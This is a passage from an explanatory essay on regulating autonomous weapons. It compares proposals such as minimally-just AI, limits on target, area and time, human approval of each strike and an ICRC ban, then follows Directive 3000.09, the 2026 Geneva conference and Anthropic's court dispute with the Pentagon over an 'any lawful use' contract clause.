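How the risk is shared also matters. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but a million people now face five times their former risk for the benefit of everyone else. Simpson and Müller find this objectionable. They would accept a policy that removed the risk for half the population and halved it for the rest, because nobody would be worse off. They think robots could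 work this way, by taking one side's soldiers out of danger while making the other side's civilians safer.

A classifier's mistakes may not fall evenly on civilians. If robots halve the average risk but often mistake armed shepherds for fighters, the shepherds may be in more danger than before. Robots would have to lower the risk for them as well as for the average civilian. An army that risks no soldiers may also attack more often. If each attack is half as dangerous to civilians but the army carries out three times as many, the total risk to civilians is one and a half times what it was.

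Holding machines to the law gives engineers a standard they can test, and it could reduce both crimes of anger and mistakes about who is a civilian. But it does not protect the bathing soldier, whom the law allows to be attacked. Simpson and Müller's calculation doesn't protect him either, because it covers only people who are not liable to attack, and they use the conventional line between combatants and civilians to decide who is liable. Anyone who treats compliance with the law as sufficient must also answer Linda Eggert's objection that some of the law's permissions may be justified only when humans exercise them.

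### Programming only the clearest prohibitions

In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a much simpler system than Arkin's governor. They distinguish a "maximally just" machine, which would make complex ethical decisions, from a "minimally just" one, which only has to recognise things it clearly must not attack, such as a red cross or an obvious surrender, and then hold fire. An army could add this ability to weapons that people already aim. For example, a missile on its way to a building could turn aside if its camera detected a red cross on the roof.

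With this approach, the designer doesn't need a formula for proportionality or a theory of mercy. The program can only cancel attacks, so its mistakes may waste missiles or spare enemy fighters but never add a target. This could prevent some of the worst accidents with little downside.

The program's benefits depend on how people respond to it. If it recognises 80 per cent of marked ambulances and soldiers stay as careful as before, it prevents four in five mistaken strikes on those ambulances. But if soldiers start to rely on the missile to correct them, and mistakenly aim at five times as many ambulances, just as many will be hit as before. An enemy could also illegally paint red crosses on ammunition lorries, and the missile would turn aside from them.

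Even a perfect program of this kind would leave most of the earlier problems unsolved. Road crews and unmarked vans collecting the wounded have no protective emblem, and surrender is much harder to recognise than a painted symbol. The girl with the goats would be in as much danger as before, unless the designer added children to the list and accepted the problems that rule creates. Scholz and Galliott's proposal therefore works best as an extra safeguard on a weapon whose target a person has already chosen.

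### Limiting targets, places and times

Armies can also avoid many hard cases by keeping autonomous weapons away from places where those cases arise. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls for a treaty that would ban the most dangerous autonomous weapons and limit the types of target, area, duration, situations and scale of use for the rest. Maciek Zając similarly recommends using autonomous weapons where there are no civilians.

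Limiting an autonomous weapon to a smaller area and a shorter time can greatly reduce the risk of a mistake, even if its classifier is no more accurate, because it is likely to meet fewer things it would misidentify. Suppose that on each kilometre of a certain road, a civilian vehicle that the program would mistake for a tank appears on average once every 100 hours. A drone that watches ten kilometres for two hours has about an 18 per cent chance of meeting at least one such vehicle. If it watches one kilometre for ten minutes, the chance is less than 0.2 per cent.

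A time limit that expires shortly before an armistice can also protect people whom the law does not, such as the cook.

These limits work well at sea or in an empty desert, but many wars are fought in towns, where an army that observed them strictly could hardly use the weapons. Commanders would be tempted to relax the limits. A map showing an area without civilians may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. A weapon restricted to military hardware can still kill people, because tanks and warships have crews, some of whom may be asleep or trying to surrender.

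### A human decision for each attack on people

If an operator has to approve each attack on a person, the designer doesn't need to foresee cases like Orwell's soldier holding up his trousers. The operator can notice this and decline to fire. Approval also means that someone has considered the particular target, which Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti think a state owes the people it kills. Alex Leveringhaus's argument about the ability to refuse also supports requiring this approval.

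A common objection to requiring human approval for attacks on people is that humans are too slow. They are too slow for missile defence, but the rule wouldn't apply to shooting down missiles. The objection is more serious when one operator supervises many drones. If 60 drones each find a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has ten seconds for each decision. If a proper check takes two minutes, the army needs twelve operators. It also needs a radio link to every drone, which the enemy can jam. An army that expects its enemy to fight without these delays may decide that they would put it at too great a disadvantage.

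Operators may also approve whatever the machine recommends. In 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system labelled the jet as a missile. A British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had taught them to trust the system. On the *Vincennes*, the crew overlooked correct information from the computer, so telling operators always to trust the machine or always to trust themselves would not solve the problem.

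Yuval Abraham (2024) reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli officers often took about 20 seconds to approve a target marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli army disputed this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

An operator who always defers to the machine prevents no errors but can still be blamed for them. In the earlier example, a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time wrongly flagged an average of 47.5 civilians in a town of 1,000 people. An operator who catches 80 per cent of these errors leaves 9.5 civilians in danger, while one who catches 10 per cent leaves about 43. An army can help operators catch more errors by limiting how many decisions they make in an hour, or by having them identify the target before they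 see the machine's label. It could also insert false targets from time to time to test whether operators are paying attention.

Even an attentive operator sees only what the drone's sensors transmit, and may be cruel where another operator would show mercy. Governments have also been discussing a weaker requirement than a separate human decision for each attack. According to ThePrint, the draft text before the Geneva negotiators in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". An army could claim to meet that standard by having a commander choose the area and the hour.

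### A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to rule out the hardest cases. In August 2026, it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

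The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also argues that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire them.

Simpson and Müller's argument suggests, in reply, that if a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would leave civilians in greater danger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a machine is possible, and nobody yet has the evidence to settle it. But even if one careful army had an accurate weapon, the ICRC's concerns about police and armed groups would remain, because other users might have different targets and fewer scruples.

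A ban would spare designers from writing rules about surrender, child scouts or bathing soldiers. It would not protect those people from soldiers with rifles or from remotely controlled drones. It would also prevent an autonomous drone from shooting the boy with the machine gun to save the refugees.

Two earlier cases show how differently the proposals work.

| Proposal | Road crew that looks like bombers | Bathing enemy soldier |
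|---|---|---|
| Hold machines to the law | Safer if the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers | The machine may fire |
| Program only the clearest prohibitions | No extra protection | The machine may fire |
| Limit targets to military hardware, away from civilians | The machine doesn't target them | The machine doesn't target him |
| Require a human decision for each attack on people | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator |
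| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | Only a person may decide to attack them | Only a person may decide to attack him |

### American policy

The main American policy on these weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The 2023 revision also doesn't ban autonomous weapons that target people.

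The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

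Officials can use these reviews to ask what a weapon would do about a child scout, but the directive doesn't contain the answer. It is also an internal policy, so the Pentagon can loosen it without asking Congress or other countries.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

International rules would be harder to change, but states have not agreed to write binding ones. At the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary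 norms, and Russia argued that IHL already governs the weapons.

On 21 November, the conference instead gave its group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an international instrument. States will decide later whether to make it binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that at about two in the morning, in the last hours of the talks, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.

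The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding treaty. In August, it had objected that the experts' draft contained no ban on targeting people and no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

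The experts can still propose prohibitions, but the mandate doesn't require them to, and any state can block the result. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for anti-personnel mines. It would bind only the states that joined, and they could also leave. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of threats from Russia. The ICRC points to a more hopeful precedent in the convention's own protocol on blinding laser weapons, which banned them before they were widely used.

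### "Any lawful use"

In the United States, a similar disagreement arose over a contract. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies began using in 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

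Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

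The Pentagon argued that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memorandum that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". He also warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and said it had demanded a role in approving operational decisions. He later said this last claim referred to a meeting where Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that commanders face uncertainty if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

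Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and Amodei refused the day before. On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The department relied on two laws for its formal designations, as Anthropic (2026) noted in a court brief, so the company challenged them in two courts.

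The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process, and violated the law on supply-chain risks. It treated as undisputed that Anthropic can't access or change Claude once the model is running on the Pentagon's systems. The court also said the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

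The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, upholding the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk of the kind the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarises the majority's reasoning that weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's responsibility. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November.

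Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither ruling determines whether Claude is fit to control a weapon or whether a machine should carry out every attack the law allows. The "any lawful use" clause doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do everything lawful. Its commanders can still write stricter rules of engagement, and its directive applies. The department can change both by itself, but it needs the supplier's consent to remove a restriction from the supplier's contract.

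Anthropic's restriction excluded a whole category of use, much as the ICRC's ban would, and didn't try to separate acceptable attacks from unacceptable ones. Its stated reason was that Claude wasn't reliable enough, not that killing the bathing soldier would be wrong. That reason would no longer apply if Claude became reliable enough, but the soldier would still be a lawful target. A supplier's restriction also covers only its own product, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.
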